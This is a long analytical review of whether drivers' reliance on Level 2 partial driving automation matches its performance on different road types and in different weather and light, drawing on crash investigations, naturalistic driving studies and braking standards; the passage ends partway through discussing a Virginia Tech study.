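# Whether drivers' reliance on partial driving automation matches its performance across road types and conditions

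## What would it mean for reliance to match performance?

Partial driving automation steers and controls speed at the same time while the driver keeps watching the road and remains responsible for the car. It is also called Level 2, a term from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. The standard defines six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. A Level 2 system typically combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, with lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Adaptive cruise control on its own counts as Level 1.

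In a letter requesting crash data from Tesla, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2022) divided driving into six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers, and making the car noticeable to others with lights and signals. A Level 2 system handles the first two, and the driver remains responsible for the rest.

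The driver's and the system's tasks overlap, because the systems also brake for some obstacles. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such system, which Ford designed to detect obstacles and slow for certain ones, while the driver still has to detect hazards and take over when the automation fails. The SAE table of roles, which a law firm reproduces in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, also makes the driver responsible for judging whether and when to engage a driver-assistance system.

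Five systems come up again and again in the research and the crash files:

- Autopilot, from Tesla, pairs adaptive cruise control with a lane-centering feature called Autosteer.
- Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also from Tesla, attempts whole trips, including turns and traffic lights, under the driver's supervision.
- BlueCruise, from Ford, pairs adaptive cruise control with lane centering and allows hands-free driving on certain freeways.
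- Super Cruise, from General Motors (GM), allows hands-free driving on roads that GM has mapped in advance.
- Pilot Assist, from Volvo and its sister brand Polestar, adds lane centering to adaptive cruise control.

In January 2026 Tesla dropped Autopilot as standard equipment on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Existing owners keep what they bought, as Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot* notes, so many cars still have it. That October, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany objected that the old name misled people, but the American name stays, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

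### Reliance, trust and calibration

Reliance is what the driver does with the system: switching it on, leaving it on, and watching the road less because it is on. Trust is the attitude behind that behavior. *Trust in automation* (2004), a widely used review of the psychology, argues that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or situations too unpredictable, for the user to understand it completely. Most people who buy a car with lane centering don't understand the system completely.

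Calibration is the degree to which trust or reliance rises and falls with how well the system performs. A driver who has the same middling confidence on every road might be about right on average and still be badly calibrated, because that confidence does not change when the road gets harder.

Switching the system on and supervising it less are separate behaviors. One driver may run lane centering for an hour with both hands on the wheel and eyes ahead, while another may use it for five minutes to answer a message. Research cited in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* found that as drivers get used to partial automation, they often use it to help them do other things. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat reliance as either engaging or disengaging the automation, but they acknowledge that this is a simplification and that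 reliance is often graded.

The graded part is also much harder to measure. Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, recorded ordinary trips by ten Dutch drivers. They trained software to detect when the Teslas were steering themselves by recognizing icons on the instrument panel, and it was right more than 99 percent of the time. They also tried to infer from head position what the drivers were attending to. That classifier reached only 69 percent accuracy and did badly on other measures, so they dropped it and tracked how much drivers' heads moved instead. For this reason, evidence on where people switch these systems on is generally firmer than evidence on how closely they watch.

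### Three boundaries

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light for which the maker designed a system to work. NHTSA's definition also includes geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. In practice there are three boundaries, which often differ: where use is approved in the manual, where the software lets the system run, and where the system performs well.

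*Limitations and Warnings*, part of a Tesla Model 3 manual, describes Autosteer as "intended for use on controlled-access highways", which are divided roads that traffic enters and leaves only by ramps, with no crossings. Tesla also rules out construction zones and places where cyclists or pedestrians may be present. The software has not always been this restrictive. In 2017, according to Tesla's *Model S Owner's Manual*, a driver with no vehicle ahead could start Autosteer at 18 mph or more on a road with visible lane markings. With a vehicle in front, the driver could start it at any speed. A city street with clear lane markings would have met those conditions.

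Ford's BlueCruise limits hands-free driving with a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map and enforced by software. The hands-free mode runs only in "Blue Zones", which Ford says cover 97 percent of the controlled-access highways in the United States and Canada. BlueCruise also has a mode that requires hands on the wheel, which NTSB found has no restriction on the type of road. The geofence therefore limits where drivers may let go of the wheel, but not where the car will steer itself. GM has added a similar feature, Hands-On Steering Assist, to some 2026 and 2027 models. It works on most roads with visible lane markings when hands-free driving is unavailable, according to Chevrolet's *Troubleshooting issues with Super Cruise*.

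Weather affects where the software will operate. Ford warns that snow, fog or glare can make BlueCruise unavailable even inside a Blue Zone. Volvo's *Pilot Assist conditions and limitations* explains that Pilot Assist steers only while its camera can detect the lane markings, which doesn't quite establish that conditions are suitable. In *Super Cruise*, GMC advises against using the system in rain at all, but lists rain as a reason for the system being unavailable only when it hides the lane lines. The software would therefore seem to allow Super Cruise in light rain on a road with clear lane lines, even though GMC advises against it.

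A driving automation system can be approved for a road and available there, yet still be unable to handle some situations on it. GM's Super Cruise began on divided highways. In 2019, GM TechLink announced an expansion to divided high-speed main roads with a limited number of intersections and traffic signals, and by August 2026 the network also included mapped secondary roads, according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026). Yet GMC warns that Super Cruise does not brake for traffic lights or stop signs and does not detect vehicles crossing the road ahead.

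Partial automation also has gaps on freeways, the kind of road where hands-free driving is allowed. NTSB reports that above 65 mph, an ordinary freeway speed, the adaptive cruise control in the Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The limit is not in the owner's manual, so even a conscientious owner who reads it could remain unaware of the limit.

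Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has almost no limit on road type. Drivers may use it on "any type of roadway, including residential and city streets", according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, though another edition of the manual has "most roadways" instead. Drivers therefore have to find the limits of its performance largely by themselves. Tesla lists some hard cases, such as narrow roads with oncoming cars, but it also tells drivers never to predict whether the system will stop at an intersection or continue through it. This is sound safety advice, but it is hard to reconcile with calibration, because deciding where to rely on a system means predicting how it will behave. A driver who took the warning literally would have to supervise as closely as possible everywhere.

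### What counts as a highway?

Even the limits that manuals set on where a system should be used are often unclear. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, noted in *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019) that manuals sometimes describe a system only as being for "highway use". That wording does not settle whether the system is meant for arterials, which are main roads other than freeways and usually have intersections and traffic lights. Arterials often resemble the roads the makers had in mind, with high speed limits and free-flowing traffic, but many manuals advise against using the systems on roads with intersections. According to IIHS, the systems it described ignored traffic lights and stop signs, could have trouble with stopped vehicles and cross traffic, and could drift out of the lane in intersections.

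Carmakers use the word "highway" inconsistently. In a quick guide to the Mach-E, Ford (2021) describes lane centering as working "on highways" without specifying which kind. Ford's material on hands-free driving uses the narrower term "controlled-access highways", which it defines as interstates, freeways or expressways. GM uses the word more broadly, and Chevrolet's *How to use Super Cruise* refers to "both divided and non-divided highways". An owner who applied Chevrolet's sense of the word to Ford's quick guide would conclude that a two-lane rural road was suitable for lane centering.

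Manuals from the same maker can also differ on where a system should be used. Tesla's Model 3 manual describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, while its Model S manual describes it as intended for "multi-lane roadways with clear lane markings". A four-lane arterial with clear markings fits only the second description. Polestar's *Pilot Assist* describes its system as "primarily intended for use on motorways and similar major roads", which arguably include arterials. Volvo's *Pilot Assist limitations* tells drivers not to use the system of the same name in city traffic or at intersections. Following both documents strictly on an arterial might mean switching the system off before each intersection and on again after it, which many drivers seem unlikely to do.

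Researchers face the same problem, since they need some standard for calling a mile of use inappropriate. Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019) were right to hedge in *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, writing of "potential misuse" on classes of road where manuals indicate that use "may be inappropriate".

### Matches and mismatches

With the boundaries in view, it is possible to say what matching would be. For the decision to switch on there are four cases.

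| | System performs well here | System performs badly here |
|---|---|---|
| Driver uses it | Match | Mismatch (misuse) |
| Driver leaves it off | Mismatch (disuse) | Match |

Lee and See call the mismatches misuse and disuse. Misuse happens when people inadvertently violate the assumptions the automation depends on, so the word does not imply recklessness. Disuse happens when people reject what the automation can do.

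Misuse is the more dangerous mismatch, because it can end in a crash. With disuse, the driver loses whatever benefit the system would have brought, and that benefit is uncertain. Ian Reagan of IIHS said in 2019 that driving automation could reduce crashes by removing some human error, but he expected no such reduction soon, partly because drivers used the systems so little. Disuse is also harder to diagnose. A driver may leave the system off on a suitable freeway out of distrust, which is a matter of calibration, or for unrelated reasons, such as an exit two miles away or a lapse in the subscription that hands-free driving requires.

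Whether a system "performs well" is also hard to establish, because performance comes in degrees and nobody has measured it on every mile of road in every kind of weather. Studies of use therefore tend to treat the limits set by the manual or the design domain as a proxy for performance. This works only to the extent that those limits match where the system actually performs well, and they may well not match on an arterial in light rain.

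The table also doesn't cover supervision. A driver who uses the system on a clear freeway while reading a phone falls in a "match" box but is plainly relying on it too much. Under the makers' rules, the driver must watch the road constantly and everywhere, so any drop in attention is overreliance, however easy the road. Calibration is a looser standard, under which attention only has to vary in the right direction. A driver who looked away a little on empty freeways and never in town would be well calibrated but would still break the makers' rules. The strict standard seems right for safety, because failures like the Mach-E's with stationary vehicles are rare, come without warning, and happen on easy roads. The looser standard is still useful because it can show whether drivers notice the difference between one road and another at all.

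### Two ways to count use

Studies of where people use partial automation report two quantities that are easy to confuse. The usage rate is the share of miles on a given kind of road that are driven with the system on:

usage rate on road type *r* = miles on *r* with the system on ÷ all miles on *r*

The other is the share of all automated miles that fall on that kind of road:

share of automated miles on *r* = miles on *r* with the system on ÷ miles on all roads with the system on

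The two measures have the same numerator but different denominators. The usage rate shows how often drivers choose to rely on the system when they are on a given kind of road, so it is the quantity to compare with performance. The share of automated miles also depends on how much driving people do on each kind of road. Someone who seldom leaves town could have a low usage rate on arterials and still drive most of their automated miles there. The share is the better guide to exposure, meaning where a car with the system on is likely to be when something goes wrong.

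A little algebra connects them:

share of automated miles on *r* ÷ share of all miles on *r* = usage rate on *r* ÷ usage rate on all roads together

A large share of automated miles on freeways is not enough to show that drivers favor freeways for automation. That share must also be larger than the freeways' share of all the miles they drive.

The wording of published results makes it easy to confuse a usage rate with a share of automated miles. Reagan and colleagues state in their abstract that the highest percentage of mileage driven with automation on, 39.5 percent, was on interstates and other freeways. This reads as if 39.5 percent of automated miles were driven on those roads. The IIHS account shows that drivers of one of the two car models in the study had automation on for 39.5 percent of the miles they drove there.

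Other measurement choices also affect usage rates. Stapel and colleagues counted time instead of distance, which gives slow traffic more weight. They also separated time when the system was steering from time when it was on standby, switched on but waiting for usable lane markings. A usage rate reflects drivers' choices only where the software lets them choose. Hands-free Super Cruise is available only on roads GM has mapped, so a lack of use on other roads doesn't reflect drivers' judgment.

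## How does performance change with road type, weather and light?

A partial automation system repeats the same steps many times a second. Sensors measure the scene, and software locates the lane and any objects in the way. The system then chooses a path and a speed and converts them into steering torque, throttle and braking. The tires must then supply the force. A bad road or bad weather can disrupt any of these steps, but the car can warn the driver only about problems that its sensors or map reveal.

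The Ford Mustang Mach-E has a fairly typical set of sensors. The NTSB lists a camera at the top of the windshield, five radar units behind the bumpers and a detailed map from an outside supplier. The camera finds the lane, because flat paint returns almost no radar echo. Radar uses the echoes of radio waves to measure how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. It tracks moving vehicles well, even in the dark, but is poor at identifying motionless objects. The software combines the camera and radar data, which is called sensor fusion.

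### Finding and following the lane

Much of the public evidence on steering comes from OpenLKA, a collection of recordings from more than 60 car models. LKA stands for lane keeping assist, a looser term than lane centering that can also cover systems that only nudge a car back from a line. Starting in summer 2024, researchers drove over 200 hours in Florida, using the steering function as much as they safely could, and volunteers elsewhere added over 80 hours of everyday driving. In *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the recordings to sort failures into errors of perception, planning and control.

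The researchers counted a drift of more than 0.25 m from the center of the lane as a significant deviation, and a drift of more than 0.65 m, or the system switching itself off, as a critical failure. An ordinary car centered in a 12-foot lane has roughly 0.9 m to spare on each side. On nearly straight roads with clear markings and good visibility, the cars stayed within about 0.2 m of the center.

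Lane detection fails when the camera cannot distinguish lane lines from pavement. In one recording on a white road with white lines, the car drifted 0.4 m right and then 0.8 m left while a large truck was passing on the left, and the driver took over. Worn paint has a similar effect. Spray and snow hide the lines, and low sun can wash them out by overexposing the image. The lines may also stop at ramps and merges, where some cars stayed on the correct path while others detected the wrong line and swerved.

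Planning can go wrong even when the camera detects the lane markings. Wang and colleagues describe a Hyundai Ioniq 5 that detected the markings clearly in a merge but moved 0.4 m to the left when the right side of the lane changed shape. Its steering later switched off. A Ford Mach-E stayed centered where the road divided, and the researchers guess that this is because its software follows whichever line has not changed. The two cars were on different stretches of road, so the results don't show which system is better, but they do suggest that better planning can make up for confusing markings.

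Construction creates the same difficulty by shifting lanes sideways. *OpenLKA* (2025), the paper that describes the dataset, groups these shifts with merges and splits, and reports that steering becomes inconsistent when the paint is also worn. NTSB found that a work zone does not in itself switch off hands-free BlueCruise, although a closed or narrowed lane usually does. The system also does not slow down for a lower speed limit unless the driver has turned on the option that adjusts cruising speed to posted limits.

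On sharp curves the weak point is control. The sideways acceleration a car needs is *v*²/*R*, where *v* is its speed and *R* the radius of the curve, less whatever help the banking of the road gives. Carmakers cap how much torque the steering motor may apply and how quickly it may apply it, so that a fault cannot wrench the wheel. Wang and colleagues show that, at constant speed and with steady banking, the torque has to build at a rate of

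d*T*/d*t* = *K* *v*³ × d(1/*R*)/d*x*

Here *T* is the torque, *K* is a constant for the car, 1/*R* is the curvature and *x* is distance along the road. Because speed is cubed, the torque has to build about four times as fast at 72 mph as at 45 mph on the same curve. If the motor reaches its cap, the car runs wide. One Ioniq 5 in a sharp left-hand bend ended up 1.2 m to the right of center, which would put an ordinary car over the line.

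The researchers estimate from a statistical model of the failures that the risk of deviation rises markedly once curvature passes 0.006 per meter, a radius of about 167 m. Curves that tight are normal on ramps and rural roads but rare on the main lanes of a freeway. The researchers also report that reliable operation typically degrades above 60.7 mph. They trained the model on recordings selected for problems, so this figure doesn't describe freeways in general and is better read as a rough indicator than as a speed at which lane centering stops working.

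Curves also add little outward drift on average, about 5 cm at a curvature of 0.006 in their regression. The danger comes from the occasional bend that needs more torque than the steering can supply. A driver who has watched the car handle many gentler bends has little reason to expect this.

Curvature and lane markings mattered most in the model, followed by weather and lighting. The ranking partly reflects where people drove, since Florida has almost no snow. The cars' position came from openpilot, an open-source driving program that ran on a separate camera. It too had to find the lane markings, so the measurements are probably least reliable where the markings are worst.

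### Does the car report that it has lost the lane?

Lost lane markings should be among the easier failures to warn drivers about, because the software has some measure of confidence in its lane detection. Many cars display an icon showing whether they detect the lane. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked that icon against other evidence, using 39,800 seconds of difficult driving from the OpenLKA recordings. The sample covered 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda.

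Nobody can say for certain whether the lane lines were detectable in a given second, so the researchers used a latent-class model, a method from medical testing for judging several imperfect tests when no perfect one exists. The model treated three signals as imperfect indicators of whether the lines were detectable: the car's displayed status, openpilot's confidence in the lane lines, and hard steering by the driver. It estimated how often each signal was right from the pattern of agreement among them.

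The displayed status showed a loss in only 47 percent of the seconds in which lane perception was degraded (95 percent confidence interval 34 to 62 percent). Honda's figure was 79 percent, against 46 for Toyota and 44 for Hyundai. Yang and colleagues also looked at stretches of two seconds or more in which openpilot's confidence stayed low. The car never showed a loss in half of these stretches. When it did show one, it usually did so at once, so the problem is missing warnings rather than late ones. Honda missed only 10 percent of these stretches, which suggests the other makers could do better.

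The estimate depends heavily on openpilot, since the hidden state closely followed openpilot's confidence. A factory camera may sometimes have found a lane that openpilot could not. The cars' subsequent movement is better evidence of real trouble. When openpilot's confidence was low but the icon still showed a detected lane, and the driver was not steering, the car's position varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when both systems had the lane. But openpilot also measured the position, and its measurements may get noisier as its confidence falls. The driver was already steering in 78 percent of the seconds when the icon missed a lane loss.

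The icon did not follow road conditions consistently either. Hyundai's and Honda's systems reported a lost lane more often on faded markings than on clear ones, while Toyota's reported it less often. Darkness did not seem to make lanes harder to find. The systems reported a lost lane in about 12 percent of seconds at night and 21 percent by day, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lane paint reflects headlights, so a well-maintained line can stand out better at night than in low-contrast daylight.

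There was too little driving on wet roads to tell whether they change the odds of a reported loss. The plausible range ran from one-third lower to ten times higher, and the Honda recordings included no driving on wet roads.

An older road test by the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, also found that Level 2 systems could switch off with little notice, according to Waymo's *AAA study tests the limits of driver assist systems*. The article reports that the cars had a problem of some kind every eight miles on average. Waymo runs driverless cars, so it has an interest in the shortcomings of systems that need a driver, but the findings are AAA's.

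### Vehicles that have stopped, and vehicles that cross

Emergency braking, like the Mach-E's cruise control, can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car. According to the NTSB, manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking when radar alone indicates a stationary object. The Mach-E's automatic emergency braking requires high confidence from camera and radar combined, while its forward collision warning requires less.

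The camera has to recognize the back of a stopped car early, but at long range the car fills only a small part of the image, and at night it may be little more than a pair of lights. Ford cautions owners that detection is limited at night for vehicles without tail lights. It also told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar-camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. In one of the fatal BlueCruise crashes, the system registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 15 m away.

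This problem is separate from the Mach-E's cruise control ignoring such vehicles above 65 mph, which is a fixed rule that Ford could print in the manual or show on the dashboard. When the software fails to recognize a particular car, it gives no warning because it treats the road as clear. Recognition remains difficult below 65 mph, where the rule no longer applies.

Cross traffic is hard for radar to detect for a related reason. Radar measures speed along the line of its beam, and a car crossing at a right angle has almost no speed in that direction, so its echo can resemble that of the fixed background. Lane markings also usually stop at intersections, but Yang and colleagues found no clear increase in reports of a lost lane there. Pedestrians and cyclists are more common at intersections than on freeways, and the Mach-E's emergency braking responds to them only up to 50 mph, which is slower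 than traffic on some arterials. Intersections, unlike stopped cars, are on the map, so a carmaker could warn drivers about each one in advance.

Standard tests have covered stopped vehicles for years, mostly at low speeds. In an early comparison of five Level 2 cars from model years 2016 to 2018, IIHS engineers drove toward a stationary target at 31 mph. NTSB compared the tests in use when Ford built the two Mach-Es that crashed:

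| Program | Top speed in the stopped-vehicle test |
|---|---|
| US government ratings | 25 mph for automatic braking, 45 mph for warnings |
| IIHS | 25 mph, raised to 43 mph in April 2025 |
| Euro NCAP, the European rating program | about 50 mph |

The Mach-E did well in all three. Euro NCAP has since added a test in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals another vehicle, at up to 56 mph, but the revealed vehicle is moving. None of these tests puts a stationary car in front of one traveling at 70 mph, so a good rating is little evidence of how a car would perform in the situation that killed people.

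NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 24, 2026) reports that in preliminary tests, automatic braking on 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA gave no speeds or failure rates, so it isn't possible to say how much worse the cars did in the dark. Still, darkness appears to be a much bigger problem for detecting objects than for detecting lanes.

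### Rain, snow, fog and glare

In 2021, AAA and the research center of the Automobile Club of Southern California tested cars in simulated moderate to heavy rain. AAA's *Rained Out* reports that cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stopped vehicle in 17 percent of runs at 25 mph and, as ABC News (2021) also reported, in a third of runs at 35 mph. With lane keeping, the cars veered outside the markings 69 percent of the time. CarPro's *AAA Heavy Rain Affects Vehicle Safety Systems* reports that the systems gave no alert in these conditions, and that a windshield dirtied with simulated bugs and grime made only a minor difference.

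Cameras and software have changed since then, so newer cars may well do better. But if collisions nearly doubled between 25 and 35 mph, which are city speeds, there is little reason to expect good results at 65 mph in the same rain.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about Full Self-Driving, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. Wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, and a camera can adjust its exposure for some bright light. That leaves fog, airborne dust, smoke and severe glare, which can build up gradually, with no single moment at which the image becomes unusable.

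NHTSA is investigating, in connection with nine crashes, whether the software fails to detect that its view has degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. This alleged defect is narrower than poor vision in fog, which affects every camera. A driver who gets a timely alert can take over.

Radar should help here, because radio waves pass through fog far better than light does, but how much it helps depends on the software. Under a rule like Ford's, a strong echo from a stopped car might still not trigger emergency braking until the camera confirms it. Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021, according to NHTSA. In its letter, the agency asks for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system.

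NHTSA also asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of reduced visibility it cannot recognize at all. Drivers would need this information to choose a safe speed. The regulator had to request it in July 2026, years into the system's use on public roads, which suggests that people outside Tesla know little about these limits.

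Snow covers the lane markings, can build up on a camera or radar cover, and makes the road slippery. The software has a fair chance of noticing the first two problems, because the lines disappear or the sensor stops returning a useful signal. *OpenLKA* also describes combinations of milder conditions, such as heavy rain or low sun on a road where the paint already has poor contrast. A car might cope with either condition alone but fail when they occur together, and testing each one separately would miss that failure.

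### Grip and stopping distance

A car can slide even when its detection and planning are correct. Grip is the hardest of these limits to warn about, because the car can measure it directly only when the tires begin to slip. Before then, the car can only estimate grip from clues such as temperature, wiper use or the look of the road surface. Adaptive cruise control generally keeps to the speed the driver set, which may suit a dry road much better than a wet one.

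The distance needed to stop has two parts, the distance covered before braking begins and the distance covered while braking:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

Here *v* is speed, *t* is reaction time and *a* is deceleration. The table assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, with braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. The wet figure is an illustration, and worn tires or standing water could make it much lower.

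| Speed | Distance before braking | Total, dry road | Total, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 30 m | 59 m | 71 m |
| 72 mph (32.2 m/s) | 48 m | 122 m | 152 m |

In the BlueCruise crash where the system registered the stopped car at 15 m, the posted limit was 45 mph and the driver was going about 72 mph. Going from 45 to 72 mph raises speed by 60 percent but doubles the stopping distance. The wet road adds 12 m at 45 mph and 30 m at 72 mph.

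Detection at 15 m does not help a driver at either speed, because the car travels farther than that before the driver's foot reaches the brake. Automatic braking removes most of the reaction time, but from 72 mph the car would still need about 74 m to stop on a dry road and 104 m on a wet one.

The same arithmetic applies to fog. If a stopped car becomes visible at 100 m, a driver at 45 mph can stop in time, even on a wet road. A driver at 72 mph hits it at about 40 mph on a dry road and 51 mph on a wet one. These figures assume a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is optimistic for a driver who has been letting the car steer and has looked away. Each further second adds 32 m to the stopping distance at 72 mph.

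### What FMVSS 127 requires

Almost every new light vehicle in the United States already has automatic emergency braking. Twenty manufacturers voluntarily promised to fit it, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they now fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, therefore matters mainly because it sets how well the braking must work.

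Under FMVSS 127, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph it must brake, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow down. The car must also brake for pedestrians at speeds up to about 45 mph. NTSB describes the requirements as also applying at night with low-beam headlights, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) mentions darkness only for pedestrians.

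Braking can save lives even when it only slows a car before a crash. In an NTSB example, cars brake at 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²) on a dry, level road. A car traveling at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet (about 45 m) before a stationary vehicle to avoid it. A car traveling at 74 mph that brakes from the same point hits the vehicle at about 39 mph. Citing a study of US crash data, NTSB puts the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent for an impact at 74 mph and under 1 percent at 39 mph.

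A car that can only just stop from 62 mph before reaching a stationary vehicle on a dry road would hit it at roughly 40 mph on a wet road, with braking at 5 m/s², unless its system began braking earlier. A car could therefore meet the standard on a dry test track and still hit the vehicle in the rain.

The lead-vehicle requirement does not cover cross traffic because a "lead vehicle", as Harris and colleagues explain, is one facing the same way in the same lane. So the standard addresses stopped cars on freeways, one of the worst gaps in current systems, but does little about vehicles crossing an arterial road.

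Most manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking standard by September 1, 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 1, 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers, because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The proposal is open for comment. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. An industry lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025.

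NHTSA's test results give the agency reason to doubt that carmakers will be ready, but they are also evidence that the standard is needed. NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

FMVSS 127 covers braking and collision warnings, not steering. NHTSA had planned to add lane keeping assist and pedestrian braking to the government's safety ratings with 2026 models, but it postponed both to model year 2027 (NHTSA, 2025).

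## On which kinds of road do drivers switch the systems on?

If drivers relied on partial automation in line with its performance, they would use it often on freeways with clear lane markings and much less elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary trips with cameras and vehicle data, without telling drivers where or how to drive. The studies that compare kinds of road all find more use on freeways. The size of the drop on other roads is less certain, especially on arterials.

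### Freeways compared with arterials

Reagan and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in a joint project of IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Volunteers spent four weeks with either a Volvo S90, which had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, or a Range Rover Evoque, which had only adaptive cruise control. The researchers sorted the miles by functional class, the US system for grouping roads by their role in the network. Interstates and other freeways are the top classes, followed by other principal arterials, the main routes that are not freeways.

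A software update improved the S90's lane centering partway through the study. According to IIHS, people who drove the car before the update used Pilot Assist on 11 percent of their freeway miles and adaptive cruise control alone on another 11 percent. Those who drove it after the update used Pilot Assist on 20 percent and adaptive cruise control alone on 8 percent.

The later group also used Pilot Assist on 11 percent of their miles on non-freeway principal arterials, a little over half their freeway rate. They therefore distinguished between the two kinds of road, but not sharply. One driver used it on 30 percent of arterial miles, a higher rate than the group's overall rate on freeways.

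Drivers' use of the steering jumped after the update improved it, as we would expect if reliance matched performance. Some of the increase probably came from drivers who would otherwise have used adaptive cruise control alone, since total automated driving on freeways rose only from 22 to 28 percent. Different people drove the two versions, so the software may not fully explain the increase.

Evoque drivers, who steer the whole time, used adaptive cruise control on 40 percent of freeway miles and 7 percent of non-freeway principal arterial miles, a ratio of nearly six to one. The ratio for Pilot Assist was less than two to one. It would be worrying if automatic steering made people less selective about where they used automation, but this comparison can't establish that because the two groups were different people in different cars. The Evoque group also had an outlier, who used adaptive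 cruise control on 41 percent of arterial miles.

It is hard to say how much of the S90 drivers' arterial use was a mistake, because functional class describes a road's role, and two principal arterials can be very different to drive on. One may run for miles between towns without a traffic light, while another has a light every few hundred yards. Using Pilot Assist on the first is close to what the makers intended, and the manuals are vague about such roads anyway. The 11 percent usage rate could be mostly sensible use on open stretches, or it could include many trips through intersections.

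The groups were also small. *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves* (Hu, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) describes what is apparently the same field test, with two Evoques from 2016 and two S90s from 2017. At four weeks per loan, two cars can serve at most 26 drivers in a year, so one person can shift a group's average noticeably. If there had been 20 Evoque drivers with equal arterial mileage, the one at 41 percent would have accounted for about 2 of the group's 7 percentage points. Some other volunteers never used the systems.

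### What a lower usage rate means in miles

Even with a lower usage rate on arterials, a good part of all automated driving can take place there. Suppose that a driver with the updated S90 covers 600 miles on freeways and 400 on arterials. This mix is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic, and it ignores smaller streets. At the rates IIHS reported:

automated freeway miles = 0.20 × 600 = 120

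automated arterial miles = 0.11 × 400 = 44

share of automated miles off the freeway = 44 ÷ (120 + 44) = 27 percent

So more than a quarter of this driver's automated miles are on roads with intersections. The answer depends heavily on the assumed mix:

| Assumed freeway and arterial miles | Automated freeway miles | Automated arterial miles | Share off the freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 | 160 | 22 | 12% |
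| 600 and 400 | 120 | 44 | 27% |
| 400 and 600 | 80 | 66 | 45% |

Over 600 freeway miles and 400 arterial miles, the S90 driver who used Pilot Assist on 30 percent of arterial miles would drive 120 arterial miles with it on, as many as the average driver would on freeways. At the Evoque rates, adaptive cruise control would be on for 240 freeway miles and 28 arterial miles, so only about 10 percent of the miles driven with it on would be on arterials.

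If we crudely count every freeway mile in this example as suitable for Pilot Assist and every arterial mile as unsuitable, the driver misuses the system for 44 miles and leaves it off for 480 miles where it would have worked. Disuse is then about eleven times as common as misuse by distance, though less dangerous. Some of those 480 miles would have been in heavy merging traffic, where leaving the system off is reasonable.

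### Would the system have switched on?

A low usage rate on arterials is evidence of drivers' judgment only if the system was available there. Many steering features in early Level 2 cars did not work at low speed, and all of them needed lane markings. Pilot Assist stops steering when it loses the markings but keeps controlling speed, so a driver who left it on could be counted as using only adaptive cruise control, depending on how the researchers recorded it.

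The best evidence on this point comes from a larger study for NHTSA by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI). In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent ten cars to 120 drivers around Washington, DC, for four weeks each, between September 2016 and December 2017. The cars were two each of the Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes-Benz E350, Tesla Model S and Volvo XC90, from model years 2015 to 2017. In a conference paper with the same title, Rau, Russell and colleagues note that some of the cars steered only as they approached a lane line, so drivers who had both steering and speed control on did not always have lane centering.

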